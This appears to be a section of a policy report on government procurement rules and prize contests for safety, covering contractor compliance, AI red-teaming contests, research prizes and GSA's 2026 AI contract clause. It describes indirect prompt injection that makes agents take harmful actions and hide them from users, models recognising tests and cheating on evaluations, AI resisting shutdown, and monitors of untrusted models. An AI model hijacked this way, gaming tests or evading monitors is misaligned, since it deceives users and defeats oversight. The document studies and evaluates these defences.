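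The firearms industry's trade association dismissed the document in a response titled *Much Ado about Nearly Nothing in the End*. The association had an interest in the outcome, but it was right that the document committed no one to much.

Police forces had reason to hesitate over smart guns. An officer whose pistol fails to fire may die, while many of the benefits would go to other people, such as a child who finds the gun or someone a thief might shoot with it. The institute's contest to test the reliability of existing smart guns had also ended without a winner, according to *Gun Safety Technology*.

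By contrast, when the government ordered cars with air bags, it specified how many and paid the extra cost. With pistols, it could have promised to buy a few hundred of any design that passed a published test, and had officers train with them before carrying them on patrol. That might have failed too, since the technology may not have been ready. But manufacturers would at least have had a reason to try, and police would have had some data on how often the guns failed.

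### How contractors prove that they comply

Even when agencies buy what a rule requires, suppliers may not deliver it. The government has the most experience with this problem from its cybersecurity rules for contractors. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker 2024), a CSET study, examines what those rules imply for AI.

The Defense Department at first accepted self-attestation, in which a company declares that it meets the security requirements. In 2019 auditors examined nine contractors and found that they were failing to meet many of the requirements, including some of the most basic. In a 2022 survey of 300 defence suppliers, 70 percent assessed themselves as compliant, but only 13 percent met the minimum.

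The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The original version would have required nearly every supplier to have an outside audit before it could win a contract. Suppliers objected to the expense, and Frank Kendall, later Secretary of the Air Force, objected to letting private auditors decide who could bid for government work. The department then cut the number of suppliers that needed an audit from about 221,000 to 78,000. It began putting CMMC requirements into new contracts in November 2025, more than five years after it published the first version.

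By the draft rule's estimates, a self-assessment would cost a company about $14,300 a year, and an outside assessment with certification about $37,000. Across some 80,000 companies, the difference comes to about $1.8 billion a year. These figures exclude the cost of the security measures themselves. The cost of an assessment depends little on a company's sales, so it burdens small firms most. An outside assessment would take 7.4 percent of the revenue from a $500,000 contract, but less than a tenth of one percent from a $50 million one. A strict rule may therefore cause the government to lose some suppliers, and not necessarily the least secure ones.

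Third-party assessment has met less resistance in the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which covers cloud services, than in CMMC. An independent auditor examines the service and reports to both the company and the government, which decides whether agencies may use it. Schoemaker attributes the difference to FedRAMP requiring fewer audits and leaving the final decision to the government. FedRAMP auditors also examine a single product instead of a whole company, and one approved product can serve many agencies.

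The threat of a lawsuit can make self-attestation more reliable. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for government money can owe three times the government's losses, plus penalties. Employees who know the truth can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers. In 2022 the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle allegations that it had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity requirements. The former employee who brought the case received $2.6 million. This kind of enforcement costs the government little because it does not have to inspect every company, but it depends on someone inside the company coming forward. The company's statement must also be specific enough to be proven false. A court would have much more trouble judging a declaration that an AI model is "safe" than a claim that a company required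 two-step logins.

Schoemaker wants the government to sort AI systems into several risk levels and audit only the riskier ones. Federal guidance at the time set the same minimum requirements for an AI-controlled sorting arm on an assembly line as for a missile guidance system. Schoemaker also recommends outside auditors, as in FedRAMP, with the government making the final decision, and contract terms that require suppliers to report AI incidents. Officials should be trained before the rules take effect. The Defense Department made its cybersecurity requirements mandatory in 2017 but did not set up training for its own staff until 2020.

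These are sensible recommendations, but they depend on auditors having something definite to check. Contractors have a long list of specific security measures to follow, while NIST's framework for managing AI risks is voluntary. Schoemaker acknowledges that NIST would have to rewrite or replace it before auditors could enforce it. Companies also change their AI models often, so an approval may soon apply to a system no longer in use.

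Schoemaker is more optimistic about the wider market, and notes that governments and industries around the world have adopted NIST's cybersecurity framework as a de facto standard. But the audits show that organizations can adopt a framework without following it. Federal AI contracts were also worth only $3.3 billion in 2022, out of more than $760 billion in federal contracts.

### When a purchasing rule changes the market

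A company that faces a purchasing rule can change its whole product line, make a separate version for the government, or give up the government's business. Suppose it sells N units a year, a share g of them to the government, and earns m on each. Meeting the rule costs F a year for design and evaluation, plus a for every unit that has the new feature. A separate government version costs another s a year. If private customers will not pay extra for the feature, the annual cost of each choice is:

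- changing every unit: F + a·N
- making a government version: F + s + a·g·N
- giving up government sales: g·N·m

The company will choose the cheapest option. If it sells 100,000 units, 5 percent of them to the government, and earns $200 on each, it earns $1 million from government sales. A separate version for the government costs $300,000.

| F | a | Change every unit | Government version | Give up sales | Cheapest choice |
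|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | $2 | $600,000 | $710,000 | $1 million | Change every unit |
| $400,000 | $10 | $1.4 million | $750,000 | $1 million | Government version |
| $2 million | $2 | $2.2 million | $2.31 million | $1 million | Give up sales |

The rule makes the product safer for private customers only in the first row. The C2 requirement roughly fits that row, since companies put the features into their standard operating systems. The higher classes were closer to the other two rows.

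An agency can therefore estimate a rule's influence before adopting it. It needs to know what share of each supplier's sales goes to the agency and to other buyers who will copy its requirements, and how much a separate government version would cost. If a separate version is cheap, the supplier may sell the safer product to the government and the old one to everyone else. A supplier is more likely to change the whole line if a second version would need its own factory or maintenance team.

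Evaluation has to keep up with new versions of the product. If a company releases a version every year and a rating takes two years, agencies that follow the rule will always be about two versions behind, and officials will press for exceptions. An agency can check for this problem by comparing the average evaluation time with the average time between versions.

The agency should count purchases made under waivers and check what people actually use. These checks would have shown within a year or two that GOSIP was failing, even if every contract had complied with it.

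| | Orange Book | GOSIP | Smart pistols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's share of demand | Enough for C2, too small for the higher classes | Large, but agencies needed to reach people who used TCP/IP | Largest single buyer of firearms, but ordered none |
| Separate government version | Expensive and hard to sell in the higher classes | Easy to add to an order and leave unused | None reached production under the specification |
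| Evaluation and product cycle | Ratings could arrive after the next version | The standards themselves were unfinished | No gun won the earlier reliability contest |
| Ways around the rule | Few at C2 | Agencies could buy and use other protocols | No agency had to buy |
| What failed | Demand for the higher classes | Use after purchase | The first order |

Making a rule hard to avoid helps only if the requirement is sound. An agency that is unsure whether it is should allow waivers but publish each one with its reasons. A few waivers for unusual needs are no cause for concern, but if most agencies ask for the same waiver, the requirement is probably wrong. NIST could have learned this about OSI well before 1995 if agencies had needed a waiver to keep using TCP/IP.

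## AI safety contests and the problem of scoring safety

A purchasing rule for safe AI would need a test that a product can pass or fail, and researchers have not agreed on one. Still, several recent contests have scored some part of AI safety, or at least offered prize money for it.

| Contest or offer | What earns the money | How winners are chosen | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge, ended 2025 | Finding and repairing flaws in software | A published scoring formula | $29.5 million |
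| Gray Swan's public contests, since 2024 | Making an AI system break its rules | Software and AI judges, in some cases with human appeals | $300,000 in the largest |
| White-Box Estimation Challenge, 2026 | Estimating what a small neural network does on average | Measured error, plus a judged prize | At least $100,000 |
| Corrigibility Research Fund, 2026 | Research on AI that lets people correct it | One fund manager | $75,000 by September |
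| Inspections between AI labs, offered 2026 | Checking a rival's safety before release | No score; an independent body runs each inspection | $5–20 million |

### Repairing software

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge had the clearest scoring. Teams spent two years building AI systems to find and repair security flaws in open-source software. The organisers planted flaws in real programs, so they knew what there was to find. According to Trail of Bits (2025), which came second, a system earned points for finding a flaw, proving it existed and repairing it correctly. Speed and accuracy also counted, and the rules prohibited human help.

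The seven teams in the August 2025 final together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and repaired 43 (68 percent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37 and 25 percent. DARPA first said that it had planted 70 flaws in the final, so early reports give lower percentages. The contest may not account for all of the improvement, because the language models inside these systems also got better that year.

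The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and repaired 11 of them, all in programs written in Java. They repaired none of the six in C, as CyberScoop reported. Overall, they repaired about 80 percent of the planted flaws they found but only 61 percent of the real ones. This suggests that planted flaws may be somewhat easier to repair, though the numbers are small.

DARPA put the average cost at $152 per successful task. The cost per flaw was higher, because a task could be a proof or a report as well as a repair, and several teams could succeed with the same flaw. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives total spending on computing and language models as $359,000, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws found. Neither figure includes the prizes or the engineers' two years of work. Users of the finished systems would not have to pay for those again, so the running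 cost is still low compared with the larger rewards that companies offer for finding flaws.

DARPA also planned for adoption. After the semifinal, DARPA (2024) announced that teams had to agree to release their systems to accept prize money and enter the final. Teams released four of the seven systems on the day of the results, and DARPA and a federal health research agency added $1.4 million for teams that built the technology into software used in critical infrastructure. The contest therefore produced usable public tools, but it is less clear how many software maintainers adopted them. DARPA's programme manager said that sceptics had become "advocates and adopters", but there could be little evidence of lasting use on the day of the release. Mayhem, the winner of DARPA's 2016 contest, had a clearer path to adoption because the Defense Department paid to deploy it.

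### Making AI agents misbehave

The AI Cyber Challenge used AI to make other software safer, whereas red-teaming contests test the AI systems themselves. Participants try to make the systems misbehave, with the developers' permission. Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, has run such contests since September 2024. Most now involve agents, AI systems that can take actions such as sending an email or changing a file. The agents work in simulated settings, so successful attacks harm nobody.

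*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest that Gray Swan held with the UK AI Security Institute in spring 2025. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models 1.8 million times across 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attacks succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly. AI judges initially ruled on whether an attack had succeeded, and experts from the British institute and its American counterpart could hear appeals. The prizes came to $171,800, or less than $3 per successful attack. They rewarded speed and first successes as well as the total number of successes, to attract people with different skills.

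A later contest focused on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 participants competed for a share of $40,000 and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They report that 8,648 of these attempts succeeded. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if software confirmed that the agent had taken the harmful action and an AI judge decided that the agent's final message hid this from the user.

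The most resistant model failed in 0.5 percent of attempts and the least resistant in 8.5 percent. If each attempt had an independent chance of success, an attacker would have a better than 60 percent chance of succeeding at least once after about 200 attempts on the first model or 11 on the second. The difference matters, but even the most resistant model wouldn't stop a patient attacker.

These rates reflect the contest's participants and rules as well as the models. Participants chose which model to attack, and a few skilled people strongly influenced the results. To make the choice fairer, the organisers hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each participant. They also gave attackers more information than a real attacker would usually have, but limited them to a single message. Successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants had not run out of attacks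 when the contest ended. A larger prize or a longer contest would have produced more successful attacks on the same models.

In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched its platform with a $300,000 contest on indirect prompt injection. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI paid for the prizes, and new scenarios appeared each week until 2 November. In an interview for *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), the company's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said that clever participants in the first contest could usually defeat even the best-protected models within about a day. He said developers have since made their models substantially more robust.

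Fredrikson sells testing to these developers, but there is good reason to believe him because they have invested heavily in such defences. The improvement is hard to measure, however. Fredrikson also said that attacks now take more technical skill and that fewer people are both able and willing to attempt them. If successful attacks become rarer, the models may be safer, or the best attackers may have lost interest. NIST's cipher contests had the same problem with designs that few cryptographers had tried to break.

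Developers use the results. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating company the attacks on its own models, and gave the full set to the British and American institutes. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes the contest among the company's safety tests and lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. Repeated public attack may be becoming a de facto standard for testing agents, but there is no common pass mark, and every model in both contests failed some of the time. It is also hard to tell how much of the models' improvement came from the contests, since developers run their own tests.

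### Prizes for research

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, has found a research problem that can be scored exactly. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) describes a contest that uses small neural networks, each with eight hidden layers of 256 units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. ARC chooses the weights at random. Entrants must write a program that reads the weights and estimates the network's average output over random inputs, using limited computation. The program with the smallest average squared error wins.

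The obvious method is to run the network on many inputs and average the outputs. A "white-box" method instead estimates the average from the weights. This is easy for a single unit. Suppose the unit has two inputs with weights 3 and 4, and each input is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The weighted total then has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The unit replaces negative totals with zero, so its average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. An average of 100 random runs would typically be off by about 0.3, and an average of 10,000 runs by about 0.03.

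With more layers, the inputs to later units no longer follow a simple distribution, and exact calculation becomes hard. ARC's own methods beat sampling for wide networks but break down as networks get deeper.

ARC studies this because people may one day need to know whether a very capable AI system would undermine human control in some unusual situation. Running the system on a huge number of test cases might not show this, because it could recognise that it was being tested, but a method that analyses its internals might. A network with random weights has no aims to discover, but ARC is betting that methods for random networks can be adapted, step by step, as training changes the weights. Even so, an entrant could win the contest without bringing anyone closer to an answer about a real system.

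In 2022 ARC also ran a looser contest, with prizes for written proposals on "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when a false answer would please people more. This was closer to what safety researchers want, but the judges had to assess arguments instead of measuring errors. Hilton and colleagues now describe the ELK prizes as "more pedagogical". The new contest has one prize for the best score and another for ARC's favourite idea in a technical report, so a program with the best score cannot win all the money if people learn little from it.

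The Corrigibility Research Fund gives prizes for existing work without trying to measure anything. A corrigible AI system helps people correct it or shut it down instead of resisting. *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms, 2026) reports that the fund awarded $27,000 in July and $48,000 in September. About two dozen researchers shared the $75,000, an average of roughly $3,000 each. The largest award the paper describes, $14,000, went to Rubi Hudson for a method of constructing goals that allow later changes.

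These are recognition prizes, but Harms hopes that regular awards will persuade researchers to aim for them, which would make them work more like inducement prizes. *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) promised at least $60,000 more for mid-December, with no application needed. Harms acknowledges that the choices reflect one person's view. Having one judge saves the cost of a panel and lets the fund reward an unexpected idea, but researchers who want a prize must guess what that judge will like. Harms passed over several famous researchers because the money would do more for people still establishing themselves.

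As far as the published results show, neither of these prize schemes has yet changed a product or a standard. It would be unfair to judge basic research by that after a few months, but the lack of such changes limits what a government could expect from paying for more such prizes.

### Paying rivals to inspect each other

In October 2026 the non-profit SFC offered $5 million to $20 million for a change in how AI developers behave. *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金* (Yang, 2026) describes the plan, which SFC calls "independently supervised and peer-assisted" inspection. Inspectors would look for dangers that arise before a model's release, such as theft from a laboratory or an AI system getting data out of its test environment.

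Each inspection involves three organisations. A non-governmental auditor starts and supervises it on behalf of the public. A rival developer, working as the auditor's contractor, supplies expert staff, computing power and AI systems. The developer under inspection agrees to take part. The investor Jaan Tallinn will provide at least $5 million, plus one dollar for every two from other funders, up to another $5 million. If other funders gave $10 million, the total would reach the full $20 million.

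The people best able to inspect a frontier developer mostly work for other frontier developers, and the plan makes good use of them. A rival also has a reason to look hard for faults, as the designers of competing ciphers did. But it might exaggerate what it finds, go easy on a company that will soon inspect it in turn, or learn trade secrets. The supervisor has to prevent these problems while depending on the rival for much of the expertise.

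Even $20 million is small compared with a frontier developer's budget, but it could matter more to auditors, who have much less money. If a funder pays per inspection, it will also need a way to tell a thorough inspection from a superficial one, which is another form of the scoring problem.

Political pressure may get some of this done sooner. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported on 6 December 2026 that developers had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. If they follow through, little of the outside scrutiny will be due to SFC's money. SFC could still pay for a supervisor that the inspected company did not hire and for help from a rival with comparable technology, both of which the agreement may lack.

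### Scores that rise with general ability

Some tests described as safety tests mostly measure how capable a model is. In its SafeBench contest, the Center for AI Safety gave $250,000 to the makers of eight new benchmarks, chosen from nearly 100 entries. The Center's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reports that one of the three first prizes of $50,000 went to Cybench, which measures language models' cybersecurity skills and the risks that come with them. Such a test is useful, but a high score is a warning sign, so a sponsor that paid developers to raise scores would be paying them to make models better at hacking.

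Even when a high score does mean safer behaviour, it may not reflect any work on safety. A model that understands instructions better will make fewer dangerous mistakes, so its safety score may rise with every new version. Developers already spend heavily on making models more capable, so a prize for that score would mostly reward improvements they would have made anyway.

A sponsor can check whether a safety score mostly reflects general capability by comparing existing models' safety scores with their scores on general tests. In both Gray Swan contests, resistance to attack was only weakly related to capability. In the 2025 contest, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar general ability but differed substantially in how often attacks succeeded. GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-4o but not proportionally more robust. Resistance to attack is a better target for a prize because it apparently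 did not come automatically as developers made models more capable.

### Models that recognise a test

A refrigerator does not change how much electricity it uses because it is being tested, unless its manufacturer deliberately programs it to cheat. An AI system may behave differently if its situation looks like a test, even though nobody intended that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations.

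Cheating on tests is already common enough to measure. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has described how models cheat when tested on tasks they carry out as agents. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, cheated on ordinary tasks 8 percent of the time, averaged over 25 scenarios. A model that cheats to finish a programming task might also cheat to pass a safety test.

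More realistic tests help. Dziemian and colleagues, for example, built their programming scenarios from real software projects and records of real work. But as AI systems get better at their jobs, they will probably also get better at noticing signs that their surroundings are artificial. The alternative is to look inside the model, as ARC hopes to do, though those methods do not yet work on networks large enough to be useful.

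The tested product may also differ from the one on sale. Gray Swan's public platform uses models with their safeguards switched on, while some of its private tests use models without them. In the indirect injection contest, the organisers switched off extended reasoning in most models to allow a fair comparison with models that lacked it. Both choices are reasonable, but a buyer should know which version was tested.

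### Tests that wear out

Contestants and developers learn from any test they can see. Dziemian and colleagues note that defences with a reported failure rate of zero have failed against attackers who adapted to them. CAISI reached the same conclusion from its own experiments and recommends tests that change as systems do. New tests can also quickly become too easy. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models beat the most difficult simulated network built by the UK AI Security Institute. That test measured hacking ability rather than safety, but a safety contest that takes a year to organise could have the same problem.

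Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes research in which training agents on more attacks left them easier to hijack. A large collection may repeat one attack thousands of times with small changes. Similarly, a contest that pays for every successful attack may pay many times for the same discovery. Paying more for the first example of a new weakness would be better, though someone would then have to decide what counts as new.

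Organisers can keep the test secret. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark questions private so that they do not end up in training data. Stanford AIMS used secrecy differently in *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which ran from September to November 2026. Entrants wrote programs to predict whether a given AI system would answer a given question correctly. Stanford tested each submission on a fresh set of up to 1,000 recorded answers that it had never released. The penalty was the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, which discouraged overconfidence. Predicting an 80 percent chance of a correct answer brought a penalty of 0.04 if the system was right and 0.64 if it was wrong. Stanford offered a place on the podium and shared authorship of a paper, but no cash.

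A fresh test also protects against luck. Suppose 50 teams submit safety filters that each stop 90 percent of attacks, and the judges try 100 attacks on every filter. By chance alone, the top-scoring filter will probably stop about 97 of them. Retesting it on new attacks will probably bring its score back to about 90 and keep the sponsor from paying for an improvement that does not exist.

Keeping a test secret prevents outsiders from checking it. NIST could publish everything about its ciphers because a sound cipher stays secure even when attackers know how it works. An AI contest might publish each set of questions after using it, so that critics could examine the judging without revealing the next round's questions.

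Entrants can also attack the scoring software. Hilton and colleagues warn that a program could make ARC's tool miscount computation, for instance by changing numbers held in memory. ARC tells entrants that they are responsible for avoiding this, even if it happens by accident in code that an AI system wrote for them. That rule may be enough for a $100,000 research contest, but it would be poor protection for a $100 million one.

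### Harms too rare for a trial

The worst AI accidents may be too rare to occur during a contest. If a system fails with probability p on each of n independent tasks, the chance that it completes them all without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. A clean record on n tasks is therefore good evidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

Gray Swan's 2025 contest had about 82,000 attempts per model. If these had been ordinary tasks and a model had passed them all, its true failure rate could still have been as high as one in 27,000. At that rate, a system that carries out ten million tasks a day would fail about 370 of them. To show that a failure happens less than once in a billion tasks, testers would need three billion tasks without a failure.

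Red-teaming reduces this problem because attackers search for failures instead of waiting for them. It can prove that a failure is possible, but a search that finds nothing provides little evidence about how probable a failure is, and attackers look for what the rules reward. Some of the most serious failures, such as a system resisting shutdown only when it has a real chance of success, might never occur in a simulation. A sponsor can still score the precautions that would limit such a failure, just as the air bag tests checked whether the sensors and inflators worked without measuring deaths. The sponsor should then describe the result as evidence about those precautions.

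### Why verification hardware might suit a prize

In July 2026, Oscar Delaney, who posts as OscarD, considered many of these problems when asking which parts of AI safety a prize could pay for. Delaney concluded that prizes suit hardware for verifying how people use computing power, because engineers can specify what is needed in a lot of technical detail. Delaney did not think prizes suit alignment as a whole, because nobody can yet describe a complete solution to the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers or users intend.

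OscarD's main example comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has proposed converting data centres so that they can do only inference (running finished models) and not training (creating or changing models). If countries agreed to slow the development of more powerful AI, they could keep using their existing models while inspectors checked that nobody was training new ones. OscarD suggests an advance market commitment for a set number of conversion devices, or a prize for a working prototype that meets targets for cost and quality.

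Such a device could exploit a difference in how chips communicate during training and inference. To train a very large model, thousands of chips must exchange a great deal of data as they update it. Inference, in which a finished model answers questions, can run on a much smaller group of chips. A sealed device that limited traffic between groups of chips might therefore make large training runs impractically slow while leaving inference almost unaffected. Judges could measure both effects. They could also pay hardware experts to try to open or bypass the device, and require the winning device to withstand those attempts.

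The earlier formula for a guaranteed purchase gives a rough cost. Suppose a company would have to spend $50 million on development, has a 50 percent chance of success and would earn $500 on each device. The sponsor would have to guarantee the purchase of 200,000 devices, which at $2,000 each would come to $400 million. A prize for a prototype would cost far less, but the sponsor would get only one device and no factory to make more.

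OscarD places other safety problems between these extremes. One is AI control, which means limiting the damage that an untrustworthy system can do. A sponsor could offer a prize for a monitor, built from a weak model, that catches a stronger model's malicious actions with a given reliability and within a given computing budget. That is a reasonable target, but the sponsor must also limit false alarms. Suppose that a monitor catches 95 percent of malicious actions and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. If 100 actions in a million are malicious, it will catch 95 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, which is more than anyone would keep checking.

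OscarD considers a prize of perhaps billions of dollars for solving alignment, payable only if a diverse panel of safety researchers agreed with great certainty that someone had done so. OscarD does not favour the idea, because progress will probably come in many small steps. The panel would also have to be most certain about the systems that are best at passing tests, and wrongly declaring alignment solved could do far more harm than wasting the prize money.

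### Objections to the hardware prize

A device that blocks large training runs may not block enough. Developers now improve models partly by having them attempt many tasks and then training them on the best attempts. Producing the attempts is inference, so a converted data centre could do this and send the results to a smaller, hidden site for training. The specification would have to limit the data leaving the building as well as the data moving within it. The device also can't restrict data centres that inspectors don't know about. The target is therefore less settled than it sounds, but still much clearer than "solve alignment".

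The technology for checking what chips are doing is also at an early stage. In May 2026 more than 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without full access to them. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), their methods ranged from sensors to repeating part of a computation and comparing the results. Since nobody knows which approach will work best, this variety favors a prize over a large order for any one technology for now.

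MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers used protected hardware to test a Google model without either side having to reveal its secrets to the other. The whole test fit on one chip. Google's own services signed and verified the report on what the hardware had run, so an outsider still had to trust Google. The report on the pilot put the extra computing cost below 5 percent, based on the chip maker's measurements. Most of the expense, according to the report, was in code review and legal agreements, and a hardware prize would not speed up the legal work.

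The most serious objection is that data centre owners have no reason to buy devices that prevent profitable work. A vaccine commitment, by contrast, pays for something that patients and governments already want. Unless a law or an international agreement requires the devices, a sponsor could pay for 200,000 that stay in a warehouse. OscarD's proposal is still useful before such a requirement exists, because governments are more likely to agree to limits they can verify, and negotiators could point to a tested device as they pointed to Whirlpool's refrigerator. But this supports starting with a prize for prototypes and a public test in which people try to defeat the winning devices. The large purchase should wait until a government or group of companies has committed to installing them.

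OscarD gives two further reasons to pay later: a donor's money may more than double in the meantime, and advanced AI could help judge the entries. But safety work is much less useful if it arrives after the dangerous systems do, even if the money has grown. A sponsor that uses AI judges also has to trust them on the subject the prize exists to investigate. This is a bigger problem for essays about alignment than for hardware, where judges can measure traffic and try to break the seal.

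Any of these prizes could also speed up AI. If contests make agents harder to hijack, companies can sell them for more sensitive work sooner. That is a benefit if hijacking was the main danger, but not if the agents have other faults that nobody has tested for. The Corrigibility Research Fund won't pay for work that it expects to notably accelerate AI capabilities, and a larger sponsor could adopt the same rule. Attackers can also use the AI Cyber Challenge's open-source systems to find flaws without repairing them. A larger sponsor could let developers and defenders see dangerous results some months before everyone else.

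Verification hardware carries less of this risk than most safety research, because its purpose is to restrict what people can do with chips. Some of it would still have commercial uses, since cloud customers also want proof that nobody has read their data. A sponsor could reduce the risk further by paying only for the restriction and its resistance to tampering. It could limit how much the device may slow ordinary work, but pay nothing extra for making the data centre faster.

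## Safety terms in government AI contracts

A government can write safety terms into its contracts even without an agreed test of AI safety. For example, it can require a supplier to report weakened safeguards, or reserve the right to run its own tests. GSA, the purchasing agency that ordered the air-bag Tempos in the 1980s, adopted terms of this kind in 2026. That same year, the Pentagon tried to remove one supplier's restrictions on military use of its AI model.

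### The GSA clause

GSA published the first draft of its clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, in March 2026. The draft gave the government a licence to use a supplier's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing a task because of the supplier's own policies.

A developer can restrict a model through its terms of use, separate filters that block certain requests, or training that makes the model itself refuse. The draft clearly prohibited the first two but was ambiguous about the third. It prohibited refusals based on the supplier's policies but did not require suppliers to retrain a model or alter its weights. A supplier that switched off every filter might therefore still not have known whether its model complied.

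*GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, by the law firm Burr & Forman, called the ban on refusals a clear response to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI developer Anthropic, which had become public a few weeks earlier. But agencies can have ordinary reasons to complain about refusals. In 2025 the commercial version of Anthropic's model, Claude, refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency did not need an unlimited licence to resolve this. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

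GSA dropped both terms from its second draft, published on 17 June. The new licence covered only the purposes stated in the contract and features the supplier sold commercially, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). GSA also replaced a ban on foreign AI components with a duty to "maximize the use of" American systems.

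The June draft was stricter than the March draft on one point, compliance with the government's "unbiased AI principles". A July 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only language models that follow these principles, which call for truthful answers and political neutrality. The March draft asked suppliers to make commercial efforts to comply, while the June draft required them to ensure that their models complied. Suppliers could not meet that requirement, because no developer can guarantee that a language model will never give a false or slanted answer.

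GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes the main complaints. Palantir, which sells software that runs other companies' models, objected to being responsible for models it did not control. Nvidia pointed out that the duties could fall on publishers of freely downloadable models, who might have no contact with the government and never see its data. Some companies warned that they might sell to agencies through channels other than GSA.

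The final version came out at the end of September and took effect on 19 October.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | AI provided or used under a GSA contract | Language models that process government data | Language-model products that the government buys |
| Notice of weakened safeguards | Within seven days | Within seven days, or as soon as practicable in an emergency | Within seven days |
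| Truthfulness and neutrality | "Commercial efforts" | The supplier must ensure them | "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity |
| Government's right to suspend use | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |
| Supplier's liability for removal costs | No cap | A cap set by the contracting officer | 25 percent of the order |

The clause is a "class deviation", which lets an agency depart from its own purchasing regulation for a whole class of contracts. It remains GSA policy until the agency withdraws it or, after another round of public comment, turns it into a regulation, according to Will (2026), *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. GSA planned to include it in November in its Multiple Award Schedule, the standing contracts through which agencies order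 common products, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

The clause therefore binds only suppliers that sign a contract containing it. A later administration could withdraw the clause much more easily than repeal a law. Palantir had also argued that GSA lacked the authority to make a rule for the whole government, and issuing the clause as a deviation does not settle that question.

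### What a buyer can learn from notices and tests

The final clause requires a supplier to tell the government within seven calendar days about a change that materially weakens a model's safety guardrails or behavioural constraints. The same duty covers changes that make the model's answers more biased or less truthful. An agency that receives such a notice can stop using the model, run more tests, or keep it away from sensitive work.

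The notice may still come too late to prevent harm. An agency that sends a model 100,000 requests a day could send 700,000 to the weakened version before hearing about the change. The supplier also decides for itself whether a change is material. Defence suppliers' self-reports were unreliable even under cybersecurity rules that listed specific measures, and the phrase "decreases safety guardrails" is much vaguer.

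Under the clause, the government reserves the right to run its own automated tests for safety, bias and truthfulness. Suppose a model normally complies with 1 percent of the harmful requests in a test, and an update raises this to 3 percent. An agency that tries 100 requests would expect one failure before the update and three after it. But it would still see two or fewer failures about 42 percent of the time after the update, so it could easily miss the change. With 1,000 requests, it would expect about 10 failures before and 30 after, and would rarely miss the change. The agency could run an automated test of that size every night instead of waiting for a notice.

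But the clause does not require agencies to run tests, and it sets no passing score. Under the March draft, the government could also keep its test questions and methods secret. Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass, but a hospital or bank considering the same model learns nothing from the test if the government doesn't publish the results. The NIST cipher contests, by contrast, helped private buyers because anyone could read the analysis.

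A more useful term in the March draft would have required suppliers to make a reasonable effort to offer a new model alongside the old one before replacing it. Agencies would have had 30 days to compare them after a major update and 15 after a minor one. This would address the problem that a model can change faster than an agency can approve it, provided the agency has staff to compare the models.

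The final clause also lets the government test for things other than safety, including "unsolicited ideological content". In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation worries that officials could use this phrase to reject models whose answers they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final clause leaves less room for political misuse than the drafts did, but still leaves some. Similarly, the right to suspend a model at any time lets an agency act quickly on a safety problem, but also lets it act without a safety reason.

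### The budget office's memoranda and the European clauses

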